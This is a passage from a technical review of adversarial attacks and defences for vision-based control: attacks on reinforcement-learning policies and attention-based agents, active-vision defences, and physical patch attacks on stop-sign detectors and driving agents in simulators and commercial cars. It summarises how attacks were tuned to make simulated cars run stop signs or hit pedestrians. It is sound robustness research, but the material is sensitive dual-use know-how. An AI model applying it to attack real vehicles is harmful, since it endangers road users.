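Adversarial training is the most dependable defence for classifiers, but applying it to policies takes more than a change of loss. Zhang and colleagues (2020) attacked half of a policy's training steps, and its clean return fell from 3,168 to 174 on Hopper and from 4,620 to −11 on Walker2d. A later implementation preserved most of the clean return on these two robots, but under the strongest attack both policies did worse than ordinary ones. Attacks during training change which states the policy visits, and an untrained policy that falls over in every episode has little chance to learn to walk. The penalty on action changes worked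 better because the policy could train on true observations while the penalty covered the false ones.

Robustness also ends abruptly beyond the training budget, at least in Pong. The policy that Zhang and colleagues had made robust to perturbations of up to 1/255 kept its perfect score of 21 when Tekgul and colleagues attacked it with a budget of 0.01. At 0.02, all five of their attacks reduced its score to between −14.6 and −21.

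The size of the change in the action is the closest equivalent of a classifier's error, but it is the most misleading measure of an attack. In the DreamerV3 experiments, MAD and DAPGD shifted the actions by almost the same amount, but DAPGD reduced the walker's return by ten times as much. PA-AD caused the largest shift but only the fourth-largest loss of return. On Crafter, DAPGD shifted the actions six times as much as the universal perturbation but reduced the return by only a third as much. A robot can correct some large errors with its next few actions, while some small errors tip it over. Experimenters comparing two vision networks for a robot, with or without attention, therefore need to run the whole control loop and measure the return under at least one attack optimised to lower it.

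## Control experiments that vary attention or gaze

Very few experiments have run a full control loop and varied attention. The closest test a mask inside game-playing networks, a transformer that steers a simulated car, and cameras that move to get a better view of a suspicious object. None settles whether attention helps against adversarial attacks in continuous control, because the car experiment included no attacker and the moving-camera experiments tested only recognition.

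### A mask over the features of Atari players

*BARReL* (Bykovets, Metz and colleagues, 2022) adds a learned mask to a small convolutional network that plays Atari games. A bottleneck attention module between the first two convolutional layers produces the mask by computing weights for locations and feature channels. The module adds about 2,000 parameters to a network of 2.2 million.

Their defence uses the module's output a second time during play. If f stands for the features that enter the module and B(f) for its output, the recovery step computes

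$$f_{\text{rec}} = f \odot B(f)$$

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The network then continues from the module onwards with $f_{\text{rec}}$ in place of f. The learned maps had very high contrast, so the multiplication suppresses most features outside a few salient regions, along with the perturbation in them. The step worked only after adversarial training, with PGD on every tenth frame. Networks that had trained on clean frames generally learned maps that were unsuitable for it.

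The table gives average scores over ten games, first without an attack and then with PGD on every frame at a budget of 0.05, about 13/255:

| Network | Breakout | Ms. Pac-Man | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 166.2 / 0.4 | 1,736 / 504 | 700.5 / 29.5 |
| With attention module | 59.0 / 0.5 | 2,147 / 70 | 815 / 33 |
| Ordinary, adversarial training | 98.4 / 0.2 | 1,802 / 297 | 737 / 166.5 |
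| Attention module, adversarial training | 96.8 / 1.5 | 1,826 / 253 | 734.5 / 42 |
| The same, with recovery step | – / 6.3 | – / 687 | – / 170 |

The module alone gave no protection against attacks. In Ms. Pac-Man, it raised the clean score but lowered the score under attack from 504 to 70. The CBAM masks in image classifiers had brought no clear benefit either.

Bykovets and colleagues compare the recovery step with the best of the other four networks in each game. The scores are 6.3 against 1.5 in Breakout, 687 against 504 in Ms. Pac-Man and 170 against 166.5 in Space Invaders. The 1.5 in Breakout came from a network with attention. Switching the step on and off in the same network isolates its effect better. The step multiplied that network's score under attack by 4.2 in Breakout, 2.7 in Ms. Pac-Man and 4.0 in Space Invaders. Even so, the defended player reached only 6.5%, 38% and 23%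 of the network's clean score in those games, respectively. The paper reports no clean scores with the step switched on, so its effect on normal play is unknown.

The recovery step usually failed to restore the move that the network would have made on the clean frame. It succeeded in 36% of cases in Breakout, where choosing randomly among the four moves would succeed in 25%, and in 3% of cases in Space Invaders. The Space Invaders score still quadrupled, so this is another case where errors in single actions are a poor predictor of the return.

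The attacker knew the network's weights but not the recovery step. Since the step is a plain multiplication, an attacker who knew about it could use PGD through it without any special technique, and might remove most of the gain. Bykovets and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test adaptive attacks. They also leave continuous actions to future work, so the result covers only agents that choose from a short list of moves.

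### A transformer at the wheel

In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) compared networks on driving, a task with continuous actions. They trained each network on recordings of a human driver to predict the road's curvature from a camera image. They then let it steer a car in the simulator VISTA and counted how often the car left the road.

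One design was a small vision transformer that cuts the picture into 40 patches. The others were convolutional, including a small baseline, a larger network and a version of the baseline with SiLU, a smooth activation function similar to GELU. Lechner and colleagues trained each design normally and with adversarial budgets of 1 to 8 steps on the 255-step pixel scale. Every network drove 400 times, with 100 runs each in summer, winter, autumn and at night. The training data covered only summer and winter. The table gives crashes per 200 runs for three of the nine training budgets:

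| Network | Parameters | Summer and winter: budget 0 | 4 | 8 | Autumn and night: budget 0 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 0.44 million | 0 | 14 | 63 | 37 | 154 | 172 |
| Small convolutional, SiLU | 0.44 million | 3 | 67 | 159 | 72 | 177 | 185 |
| Large convolutional | 7.7 million | 0 | 2 | 39 | 53 | 154 | 180 |
| Transformer | 2.0 million | 0 | 4 | 9 | 68 | 155 | 142 |

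The budgets refer only to training. Nobody attacked the camera images during these drives, so the crashes measure how much adversarial training worsens normal driving, not which network would stay on the road under attack.

In familiar seasons, the transformer crashed less often than the other networks at the largest training budgets, 7 and 8. It crashed 18 times in 400 runs, while the large convolutional network crashed 56 times. Size alone cannot explain this difference, because the large convolutional network has almost four times as many parameters. The transformer had no lead at budgets of 1 to 6, where it crashed 25 times in 1,200 runs and the large convolutional network crashed 21 times.

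That lead may also come from luck in training. Lechner and colleagues trained 435 networks, 390 of them for their other two experiments, which leaves 45 for driving, one for each combination of five designs and nine budgets. A hundred runs with one network measure how reliably that network drives, but not how much a second training run would have changed it. The large convolutional network also uses batch normalisation, which the small one lacks, so even the effect of size is uncertain.

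Attention did not make the network more resistant to unfamiliar conditions in general. After normal training, the transformer crashed in 68 of 100 night runs and the small convolutional network in 36. By contrast, Bai and colleagues found that with still images, a transformer performed better on shifted data. Their other main finding was that a smooth activation function suits adversarial training, but here the SiLU network crashed far more often after adversarial training than the same network with ReLU. The two studies measured different things, accuracy under attack and unattacked driving, but a robot needs to do well on both.

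A separate experiment did include attacks, on still photographs of three hand gestures. It compared two models of similar size, ResNet-50 and ViT-Small. After adversarial training with a budget of 2, their accuracy under a 4-step iterative attack was almost the same, at 89.5% for the ResNet and 89.2% for the transformer. On unattacked photographs from a new place and time, the transformer scored 83.3% and the ResNet 76.0%. With a training budget of 4, the transformer scored 75.2% on the new photographs and the ResNet 68.6%. Together with the driving results, this suggests that a transformer may lose less ordinary performance to adversarial training, without being harder to attack.

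That loss matters on real machines. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) tested a physical robot that follows a person. A ResNet-50 detects gestures that tell the robot to start or stop following, and a second network turns laser range readings into one of seven movement commands. They did not vary attention or run adversarial attacks on the robot during the trials.

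Across seven scenarios, the normally trained vision network misread two gestures in a way that switched the robot's mode. A network trained with a budget of 1 also misread two, and one trained with a budget of 2 misread 18. In the linear model of a car, the effect of a single bad frame fades within about ten frames, but a misread gesture can leave this robot in the wrong mode until another gesture corrects it. Rare errors can therefore matter more in a system that switches between modes than in one that steers continuously.

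The laser network showed a similar conflict. With normal training, it completed all seven scenarios, but an attacker could make it output "forward" with a large object ten centimetres ahead. Training that guaranteed it would never command forward motion towards a nearby obstacle reduced the number of completed scenarios to five, four or none, depending on how strict the guarantee was.

### Cameras that move to resolve a suspicious view

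*Embodied Active Defense* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) moves the camera, whereas a mask or a transformer can only reweight the picture it receives. A recurrent perception model combines each new view with its memory of earlier ones and predicts what the object is. A policy model uses the same memory to choose how far to rotate the camera around the object. The actions are continuous and each one changes the next picture, so the system is a closed loop, but it is used only for recognition.

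The theoretical argument uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Let y be the true label, $b_{t-1}$ the memory before the new view and $o_t$ the new view. The expected reduction in uncertainty is

$$H(y\mid b_{t-1}) - H(y\mid b_{t-1},o_t) = I(o_t;y\mid b_{t-1})$$

where I is the mutual information, the amount that the view reveals about the label beyond what memory already holds. If two people are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. A view that makes one of them 90% likely leaves 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53. Wu and colleagues prove that a common training loss gives a lower bound on this information. With unlimited data and model capacity, the best policy under that loss chooses the most informative next view at each step.

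A patch can also make a network confidently wrong. If the network is 99% sure of the wrong person, its entropy is only 0.08 bits. A good view that brings it back to an even split raises the entropy to 1 bit, so a camera controlled only to reduce entropy would avoid that view. Training with the true labels counters this problem, since a confident error has a high loss, but only experiments can show whether this protection extends to an unseen patch. The training patches consisted of random pixels. In theory, infinitely many of these would include every possible attack, but in practice hardly any resemble an optimised pattern.

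Wu and colleagues tested the idea on rendered 3D faces, with the adversarial pattern on a pair of glasses covering 8% of the picture. The camera could turn by up to about 20 degrees sideways and 14 degrees up or down, and the system took four steps. In an impersonation attack, the attacker wants the system to accept one person as another. The table shows how often this succeeded as Wu and colleagues added the components one at a time:

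| System | Patch made for one view | Patch made for many views |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, random camera movement | 4.2% | 76.8% |
| Recurrent model, random camera movement | 18.1% | 30.8% |
| Recurrent model, learned camera movement | 3.1% | 11.3% |
| The same, with random patches in training | 4.1% | 7.2% |

Random movement is enough to defeat a patch that works from only one angle. Against a patch optimised over many angles, the recurrent model lowered the attack's success rate by 46 percentage points, and the learned choice of view lowered it by another 19. This is good evidence that active vision helps beyond the benefit of seeing several views. Memory also contributed more than the choice of where to look. Comparing only the full system with a fixed camera would not have revealed this difference.

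### What happens when the attacker knows about the camera

Wu and colleagues also designed four attacks against their own defence. In dodging attacks, where the attacker wants to avoid recognition, optimising the patch over random camera movements succeeded in 22.1% of cases, corrupting the perception model's memory in 10.1%, trying to make the policy keep the camera still in 16.8%, and following the gradient through all four steps in 15.8%. For impersonation, trying to keep the camera still was the most successful, at 9.4%. An attacker can therefore target how the system moves its camera, as the mathematics suggested, although this attack did only slightly better at impersonation than the one optimised over random movements.

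The attack that used gradients through all four steps had the most accurate information about the system, but it did worse than the approximation with random movements. Wu and colleagues suspect that vanishing or exploding gradients were the cause, which would be a form of gradient masking. The reported success rates are therefore lower limits on what a better search could achieve. Even so, the defence did much better than its competitors, which failed against at least 65% of the dodging attacks designed for them.

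The successor changes how the camera plans. A policy that always takes the most informative next view may return to angles it has already tried, and it cannot accept a poor view now to reach a better one later. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, trained the camera by reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r_t = L_{t-1} - \gamma L_t$$

where $L_t$ is the prediction loss after step t and γ discounts later rewards. When the discounted rewards are added up, all the intermediate losses cancel and leave $L_0 - \gamma^H L_H$ after H steps. The camera can therefore pass through an unhelpful view without a lasting penalty if its final answer is good. This method also needs no gradients through the simulator, which allowed Yang and colleagues to extend the search from 4 steps to 16.

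For faces, they report the highest success rate that any of their adaptive attacks achieved:

| Defence | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Best competing method | 78.9% | 48.8% |
| 2024 version | 22.1% | 9.4% |
| 2025 version | 14.4% | 7.4% |

The gap between the moving cameras and the other defences is large. The improvement from 2024 to 2025 is less certain, because the attacks used only about 100 pairs of faces.

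Adapting the attack to the defence mattered more for 3D objects. Six standard attacks on the 2025 system succeeded in 2% to 4% of cases, but an adapted attack succeeded in 29%. Against the next best defence, adapted attacks succeeded in 45% of cases. Testing only with the standard attacks would have underestimated the 2025 system's vulnerability by a factor of at least six.

Yang and colleagues also tested vehicle detection in the driving simulator CARLA, with patches covering a quarter of the vehicle's front. The defended detector's average precision stayed between 82.0% and 82.9% under four existing attacks, while an undefended detector's fell from 81.0% to between 28.5% and 38.9%. In the 2024 version's test with adversarial billboards, the defended detector's mean average precision was 46.6% without an attack and about 39% with one, compared with 31% to 34% for an undefended detector.

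These systems inspected simulated scenes with their cameras but did not drive, and the experimenters scored their detections. At thirty frames a second, 16 views take about half a second, during which a car at 25 metres per second travels 13 metres. A car also cannot circle an object to inspect it, because its camera moves mostly along the road. The results strongly support active vision where a robot can pause, such as at a door or over a workbench, but a moving vehicle may have to act before it has enough views.

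### Ignoring a distractor and resisting an attack

Several control policies use attention to ignore distractors, the irrelevant parts of a scene. Nobody has optimised these distractors against the network, so a policy that ignores them may not ignore adversarial patches. Such patches drew the attention of Gu and colleagues' transformers.

*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) describes the oldest of these policies, an Atari player that repeatedly queries its view and uses the results to choose its moves. This policy is also the one most closely linked to the classifier results, because Zoran and colleagues later turned its design into S3TA, the classifier that gained robustness from repeated queries. Mott and colleagues wanted to make the agent's decisions easier to interpret, and it played about as well as leading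 agents of the time. They found that the agent used separate queries for "where" and "what", which would give an attacker two things to manipulate.

Tang, Nguyen and Ha restricted the view more severely in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (2020). Their agent cuts each frame into overlapping patches, computes self-attention between them and adds up the attention each patch receives. Only the K patches with the highest totals reach the controller. With fewer than 4,000 parameters, the agent averaged 914 points in a car-racing game with continuous steering, where 900 counts as solved. It also kept working when irrelevant parts of the scene were changed in ways that made conventional agents fail.

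This selection could completely protect the controller from a patch that never reaches the top K. But a pattern that attracts attention from many regions, like those of Lovisotto and colleagues, could enter the top K and displace a patch showing the edge of the road. Selecting the top K also masks gradients, but an attacker could search without them, as Tang and colleagues did when they evolved the agent.

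More recent robot policies use foveation. In *Eye, Robot* (2025), a robot learns where to look through reinforcement learning, using several copies of the view at different scales. The comparison model sees one image at uniform resolution with the same number of pixels. When a person put a yellow cup into the scene, the uniform model divided its attention between the cup and the target, an emergency-stop button. Moving the cup slowly could make this model lose the button entirely, while the foveated model stayed on target. The foveated model could also follow a stuffed bear at about five times the distance the uniform model could.

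The slowly moving cup is a simple hand-made attack on gaze that worked on one design but not the other, which makes it more informative than a static background change. But the evidence comes from videos of individual trials, and the person did not search for the object or movement that would most distract the foveated model.

In *Look, Focus, Act*, Chuang, Zou and colleagues (2025) trained a robot with two working arms and a third arm that moves the camera. The robot learned from recordings of people controlling it through an eye-tracking headset. A transformer divides the area around the predicted gaze point into small patches and the surroundings into larger ones, which cuts the number of tokens from 324 to 20. The paper reports that the robot resisted background distractors better and performed better on some tasks that need precision.

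Fewer tokens may make an attack on attention easier. If all other scores are equal, one token among 324 must exceed the others' score by about 5.8 to receive half the softmax weight, while one among 20 must exceed it by only 2.9. But a small sticker far from the gaze point fills only part of a large patch and loses detail when the network shrinks that patch. The foveated policy may therefore resist stickers in the background but be more vulnerable to one near the gaze point.

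The gaze prediction method could also matter. In one version, a separate network finds the gaze point in the current image. In the other, the policy predicts future gaze together with the arm movements and uses that prediction for the next image. Comparing the two under a brief attack would test the mathematical prediction that misdirected gaze prolongs the damage.

### The missing controlled experiment

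The studies that used attacks or adversarial training each lack at least one part of a direct test:

| Experiment | What varied | Actions | Attack during the closed loop | Attacker knew the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari players with a mask | Learned mask | Discrete | Yes | No |
| Simulated driving | Self-attention or convolution | Continuous | No | No attacker |
| Gesture-controlled robot | Adversarial training | Discrete commands | No | No attacker |
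| Moving cameras | Memory and active vision | Continuous, camera only | Yes | Yes, in some tests |

A direct test would train policies for a continuous task, such as lane keeping or controlling one of SEBA's walking robots, from the same images and with the same reward. Half would use sequential attention, and the other half would replace each attention map with a uniform average, as in the control proposed for S3TA. Experimenters would also vary memory and adversarial training separately, giving eight combinations. Ten training runs for each would produce 80 networks, far fewer than the 435 that Lechner and colleagues trained.

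Each policy should then be tested against harmless distractors, an attack optimised to lower the return, and a version of that attack that also targets the attention scores. Whole-image perturbations and patches need separate tests, with budgets small enough that some policies still succeed.

In a simulator, experimenters can also test whether an attack works mainly by redirecting attention. At every step, they render the clean frame from the robot's current position, compute the attention map for that frame, and apply it to the attacked features. If the return recovers, the attack works mainly by redirecting attention. If the robot still fails, the attack has corrupted the content of regions that the policy needs, and better control of attention would not prevent the failure.

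Experiments on active vision should compare a learned gaze policy with a camera that moves randomly and one that replays a path recorded without an attack. The robot's task must continue while the camera moves, so that looking takes time away from the task. The learned policy would have to achieve a higher return than both under an attack designed for it, and experimenters would need to repeat the test with memory removed.

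## Driving tests that follow an attack from camera to vehicle

The simulated walkers and Atari players acted directly on a network's output. Many cars have trackers, planners and controllers between the camera and the wheels. The first road experiments measured only the vision network's output, so for several years nobody knew whether these other components would usually correct the network's errors or act on them.

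### The 2017 dispute over moving cameras

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a moving car is hard to fool because its distance and angle to a sign keep changing. They altered images of stop signs to fool YOLO, a detector that finds and labels objects in a whole scene, then printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints. At half a metre, YOLO found 65% of the unaltered prints but 29% of those altered by an iterative attack. At 1.5 metres it found 28% and 27%, so the attack had almost no effect at that distance.

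At 1.5 metres, however, YOLO also missed most of the clean prints, so there were few detections for the attack to prevent. Distance did not always weaken an attack. A coarser pattern, made with a one-step attack on a traffic-sign classifier, cut detection from 67% to 47% at half a metre and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres.

Lu and colleagues also stuck printed signs onto a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. In one run, YOLO mistook an altered sign for a sports ball in two frames. Otherwise, it handled altered and unaltered prints similarly. They concluded that a majority vote over recent frames would protect a self-driving car. But they had fitted each perturbation to a single picture, without accounting for how the view changes as the car moves.

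Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, answered within days. Ordinary adversarial examples are indeed delicate: enlarging an altered picture of a cat by 0.2% was enough to restore the correct label. Athalye then optimised one picture over many random sizes and rotations, and it fooled the classifier across all of them. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, extended the method to solid objects. It looks for an altered surface x′ that maximises

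$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_{\text{target}}\mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d\big(t(x'),t(x)\big)\big]$$

where t is a randomly chosen view, including lighting and camera noise, and d measures how different the object looks from the original. The first term rewards the wrong label on average over all views, and λ sets the penalty for visible change. A 3D-printed turtle made this way passed for a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, and the classifier recognised it as a turtle in only two.

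In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a car that approached at up to 20 mph, starting about 75 metres away. A classifier classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in 84.8% of the sampled frames. However, a person drove the car, and the researchers cropped each frame to the sign by hand.

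In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected to the cropping. They ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on videos from the sticker experiment, and both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. A detector has to locate the sign itself and rarely draws the box around it exactly, so the pattern keeps shifting within the box.

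Two months later, the sceptics themselves made stop signs that Faster R-CNN missed from a moving car (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*). Only the most drastically altered pattern worked well, and it did not work everywhere. At close range, Faster R-CNN detected one version of that sign in none of 7 frames with trees behind it, but in 22 of 24 with sky behind it.

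Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) then adapted their method to detectors in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. YOLOv2 missed the stop sign in 72.5% of outdoor frames when a poster covered it and in 63.5% when it carried stickers. They left moving vehicles to later work, but Robohub's *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* stated that a real self-driving car "would not see the STOP".

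The replies disproved the claim that a changing view defeats every physical attack, but they did not show whether a car would run the sign, because no misread frame affected the driving in any of these tests. The 2018 attack worked at distances of up to 30 feet (about 9 metres). A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop, so at that distance it would already be too late to brake for the sign.

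### Missing a sign in most frames and stopping anyway

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested how attacks on a detector affect the vehicle's driving. They printed full-size stop signs carrying five published or reproduced attacks and filmed them from the roadside position where a driver would see them. They then measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges between 45 and 4 metres.

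They then drove a simulated car at 25, 30 and 35 mph. Whenever the simulator reported a stop sign, they randomly kept or dropped the detection at the rate measured for that distance. The remaining detections went to a tracker, a planner from the Baidu Apollo driving system, and standard controllers for speed and steering. A run counted as a violation if the car crossed the stop line.

None of the five attacks caused a violation at any speed at which the car stopped reliably for a clean sign. The most successful one, the method of Eykholt and colleagues against YOLOv2, nevertheless had an average success rate of 71.2%. The detection rates by distance explain much of the contrast. The table also includes FTE, an attack that Jia, Lu and colleagues published in 2022, against the newer YOLOv5:

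| Distance | YOLOv2, clean sign | YOLOv2, attacked | YOLOv5, clean sign | YOLOv5, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% | 100% | 91.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% | 98.7% | 88.2% |
| 25–30 m | 0% | 0% | 89.4% | 48.4% |
| 30–35 m | 0% | 0% | 52.3% | 3.9% |
| 35–40 m | 0% | 0% | 25.3% | 0% |
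| 40–45 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 71.2% is a plain average over nine distance ranges, and most of it comes from five ranges in which YOLOv2 never found the clean sign either. In the other four, it missed the attacked sign 35% of the time and the clean one 24% of the time.

FTE hid the sign from YOLOv5 at long range, but the car didn't need to detect it from that far away to stop in time. The car's braking distance is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a its deceleration. With firm braking at 6 metres per second squared, this is about 10 metres at 25 mph, 15 at 30 mph and 20 at 35 mph. YOLOv5 detected the attacked sign in 88% of frames between 20 and 25 metres, which left just enough distance to stop even at 35 mph.

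The tracker also makes attacks harder. With Apollo's settings, it starts to follow an object after four detections in a row and drops it only after six misses in a row. Once it is following a stop sign, an occasional miss has no effect on the planner. An attack therefore has to work from where the detector could first find the sign to where the car can no longer stop.

### How likely is a run of misses?

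Suppose that a car stops if it detects the sign in at least one of ten frames, and that an attack hides the sign in 60% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is

$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.006$$

or 0.6%. An attack that succeeds in most frames would then fail on more than 99% of approaches. The probability rises steeply as the attack improves. It is 35% when the attack hides the sign in 90% of frames, and 82% when it does so in 98%. At twenty frames a second, ten frames last half a second, in which a car at 35 mph travels about 8 metres.

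Real misses may not be independent. Neighbouring frames show almost the same scene, and the detector missed the sign against trees but not against the sky, which suggests that the background can determine whether the detector misses a whole stretch of frames. In the extreme case, the detector would miss all ten frames on 60% of approaches and none on the rest. The average miss rate would still be 60%, but ten misses in a row would be about a hundred times as likely as if the misses were independent.

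Wang, Luo and colleagues' simulation preserved the differences between distances, but within each distance range it dropped detections independently from frame to frame. This could have made the attacks look weaker than they are, because scattered misses seldom make a tracker drop a sign. At a miss rate of 60%, the chance that the next six frames are all misses is 4.7%. But independent drops can also help the attacker by breaking up the runs of detections that a tracker needs to pick up a sign. At the same miss rate, the chance that the next four frames all contain a detection is 2.6%. Replaying the recorded sequences of hits and misses would show which effect is larger.

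### Designing the attack for the whole car

Wang, Luo and colleagues also used their analysis to strengthen the attacks, in a method they call SysAdv. It changes the sizes at which the attacker pictures the sign during optimisation. Earlier attacks drew the sizes evenly from a wide range, but a camera on a moving car does not see them equally often. A sign of width L at distance D appears s = fL/D pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. At constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has size s is proportional to

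$$\left|\frac{dD}{ds}\right| = \frac{fL}{s^2}$$

A sign takes twice as many frames to grow from 30 to 60 pixels as from 60 to 120, but sampling sizes uniformly gives the larger range twice the weight of the smaller one. SysAdv instead samples each size s with probability proportional to 1/s², and only from the stretch of road where a missed detection can still affect the outcome.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Average success, original → SysAdv | Violations, original → SysAdv |
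|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues' method, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 71.2% → 87.8% | 0% → 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 53.3% → 70.4% | 0% → 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 53.3% → 70.4% | 0% → 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 41.0% → 62.3% | 0% → 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 41.0% → 62.3% | 0% → 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 41.0% → 62.3% | 0% → 100% |

Violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average. For YOLOv5 at 25 mph, the violation rate was 10% with a further change to the attack and zero without it. Each rate comes from only ten simulated runs, but a rise from no violations to ten is hard to attribute to chance.

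An attack's average success rate does not reliably predict whether the car will stop. The redesigned attack on YOLOv5 has a lower average success rate than the original attack on YOLOv2 (62.3% against 71.2%), but it makes the car run every stop sign at 35 mph. SysAdv raised the success rate on YOLOv5 from 11.8% to 93.4% at distances of 20 to 25 metres. YOLOv5 still detected the sign in every frame between 5 and 10 metres, but by then the car was too close to stop.

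One of the original attacks, FTE, did cause violations at 35 mph when the car braked more gently, at 3.4 metres per second squared. They occurred in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source driving system. Stopping from that speed takes about 36 metres with this braking, and at that distance YOLOv5 detected even the clean sign in only a quarter of frames. Wang, Luo and colleagues do not report how often the car ran a clean sign with the same braking, so the attack may not have caused all the violations.

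A printed T-shirt designed to hide its wearer from pedestrian detectors was more effective than the stop-sign attacks, even before it was redesigned with SysAdv. Across three detectors and three speeds, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs with the original T-shirt and 82% with the SysAdv version. The original already hid the pedestrian from YOLOv2 at the distances that mattered most, in 86% of frames between 15 and 20 metres and 96% between 20 and 25. The failure of the stop-sign attacks therefore does not generalize to all attacks on driving systems.

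### Three CARLA drivers and the rules that overruled them

Wang, Luo and colleagues assembled their own driving system, but Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked three complete driving agents that other teams had entered in the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition in a driving simulator. One agent, Rails, has a network that outputs driving commands. The other two, TCP and NEAT, have networks that predict waypoints, the next few positions the car should pass through. A PID controller turns the waypoints into steering and speed by computing corrections from the current error, its accumulated past and its rate of change.

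The attacker knew the weights of each vision network but nothing about the controllers or rules around it. Wong and colleagues filmed the route from the driver's cameras, optimised patches on those pictures, and placed them in the simulated town. Each wrong prediction affected the next picture because they did not drop detections at random.

Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three driving models. TCP stopped in front of its patch in all three trials, but drove on when the patch contained random noise or had been optimised without accounting for the simulator's lighting.

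Steering was much harder to manipulate. Wong and colleagues tried it on TCP and NEAT at two locations. The patches were meant to send the car left into the oncoming lane on a straight called Road #5, and straight on at a right-hand bend called Turn #2. They shifted the direction the networks predicted, but neither car left its lane. Both systems have a rule that compares the predicted waypoints with the next GPS point on the route. If the two differ too much, the car steers towards the GPS point instead of following the network's output.

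To test whether the rules were responsible, Wong and colleagues switched them off. TCP then left its lane under the same attack. NEAT still took the bend correctly, which they attribute to its PID controller. In another test, they replaced the network's output with a constant left turn, and both cars left their lane only when the rules were off. NEAT's controller therefore passes on a strong, steady command, so the patch probably changed NEAT's prediction too little or too briefly to push the car out of its lane.

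A rule can protect steering because the route provides an independent check on direction. The GPS points do not show whether the road ahead is clear, so a rule cannot use them to check the network's braking command. Braking is also difficult to overrule safely because stopping is the usual response to doubt.

These rules have not been tested against an adaptive attack. An attacker who knew how much deviation they allow could keep the deviation below that limit. Wong and colleagues did not run the steering attack on Rails, which receives no GPS points and sends its commands straight to the car. That test would have shown how the attack affects a system with no second source of guidance. They estimate that GPS rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible at 30% or more of the locations in the town, but this does not show whether attacks would succeed at the others.

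Wong and colleagues also helped the successful attacks by disabling lighting effects on the patches, because CARLA's daylight bleached their colours. A printed patch on a real road would fade in the sun and darken in shadow. Their result shows that a stopping attack can work against a complete driving system, but it is weak evidence of how often a real patch would succeed.

NEAT (neural attention fields) is one of the few drivers with attention that anyone has attacked in a closed loop. Lechner and colleagues tested their transformer's driving without an attacker. The patch stopped NEAT despite its attention, but the experiment had no version without attention for comparison. NEAT's resistance to being steered by the patch is not evidence for attention either, because that resistance came from the rules and probably the controller. The experiment did not include the leaderboard's newer transformer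 drivers, which combine cameras with laser sensors.

### Why lane keeping is easier to attack than stopping at a sign

A car needs only one good stretch of frames to respond to a stop sign, because it decides once. Lane keeping needs a new estimate of the lane in every frame, and in the linear model of a car, a constant error in that estimate keeps pushing the car to one side.

In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021) designed road patches that look like dirt, accounting for how each wrong steering command changes the angle from which the camera next sees the patch. They tested the patches on the lane-centring software of OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system in everyday use, in 80 scenarios based on recorded drives. The attack succeeded in more than 97.5% of the scenarios and took less than a second on average, so a driver would have had little time to react.

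In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab caused a similar error in a physical car by putting a few small stickers on the road surface, which led a Tesla on Autopilot towards the oncoming lane. Together with the OpenPilot result, this is strong evidence that a control loop's repeated use of new camera images is not enough to protect a car.

### Sign recognition in cars on the market

Commercial sign recognition has proved harder to fool. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models from leading brands with stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. They had no access to the cars' software, so they used three published methods to design stickers against two public detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. They counted an attack as successful if the dashboard failed to show the sign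 when the driver needed it.

Of 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign, 28 failed in all three trials. The other two succeeded in all three, both against the stop-sign recognition of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer between research models. One of the two successes used Eykholt and colleagues' method, which had transferred in only 18.9% of cases in the original tests, so a low average transfer rate does not mean that every car is safe.

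Wang, Xie and colleagues suspected that the cars keep detected signs in memory, and tested this with stationary vehicles. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there. The sign stays in memory until the car passes the sign's location, whereas ordinary tracking typically drops an object within three seconds.

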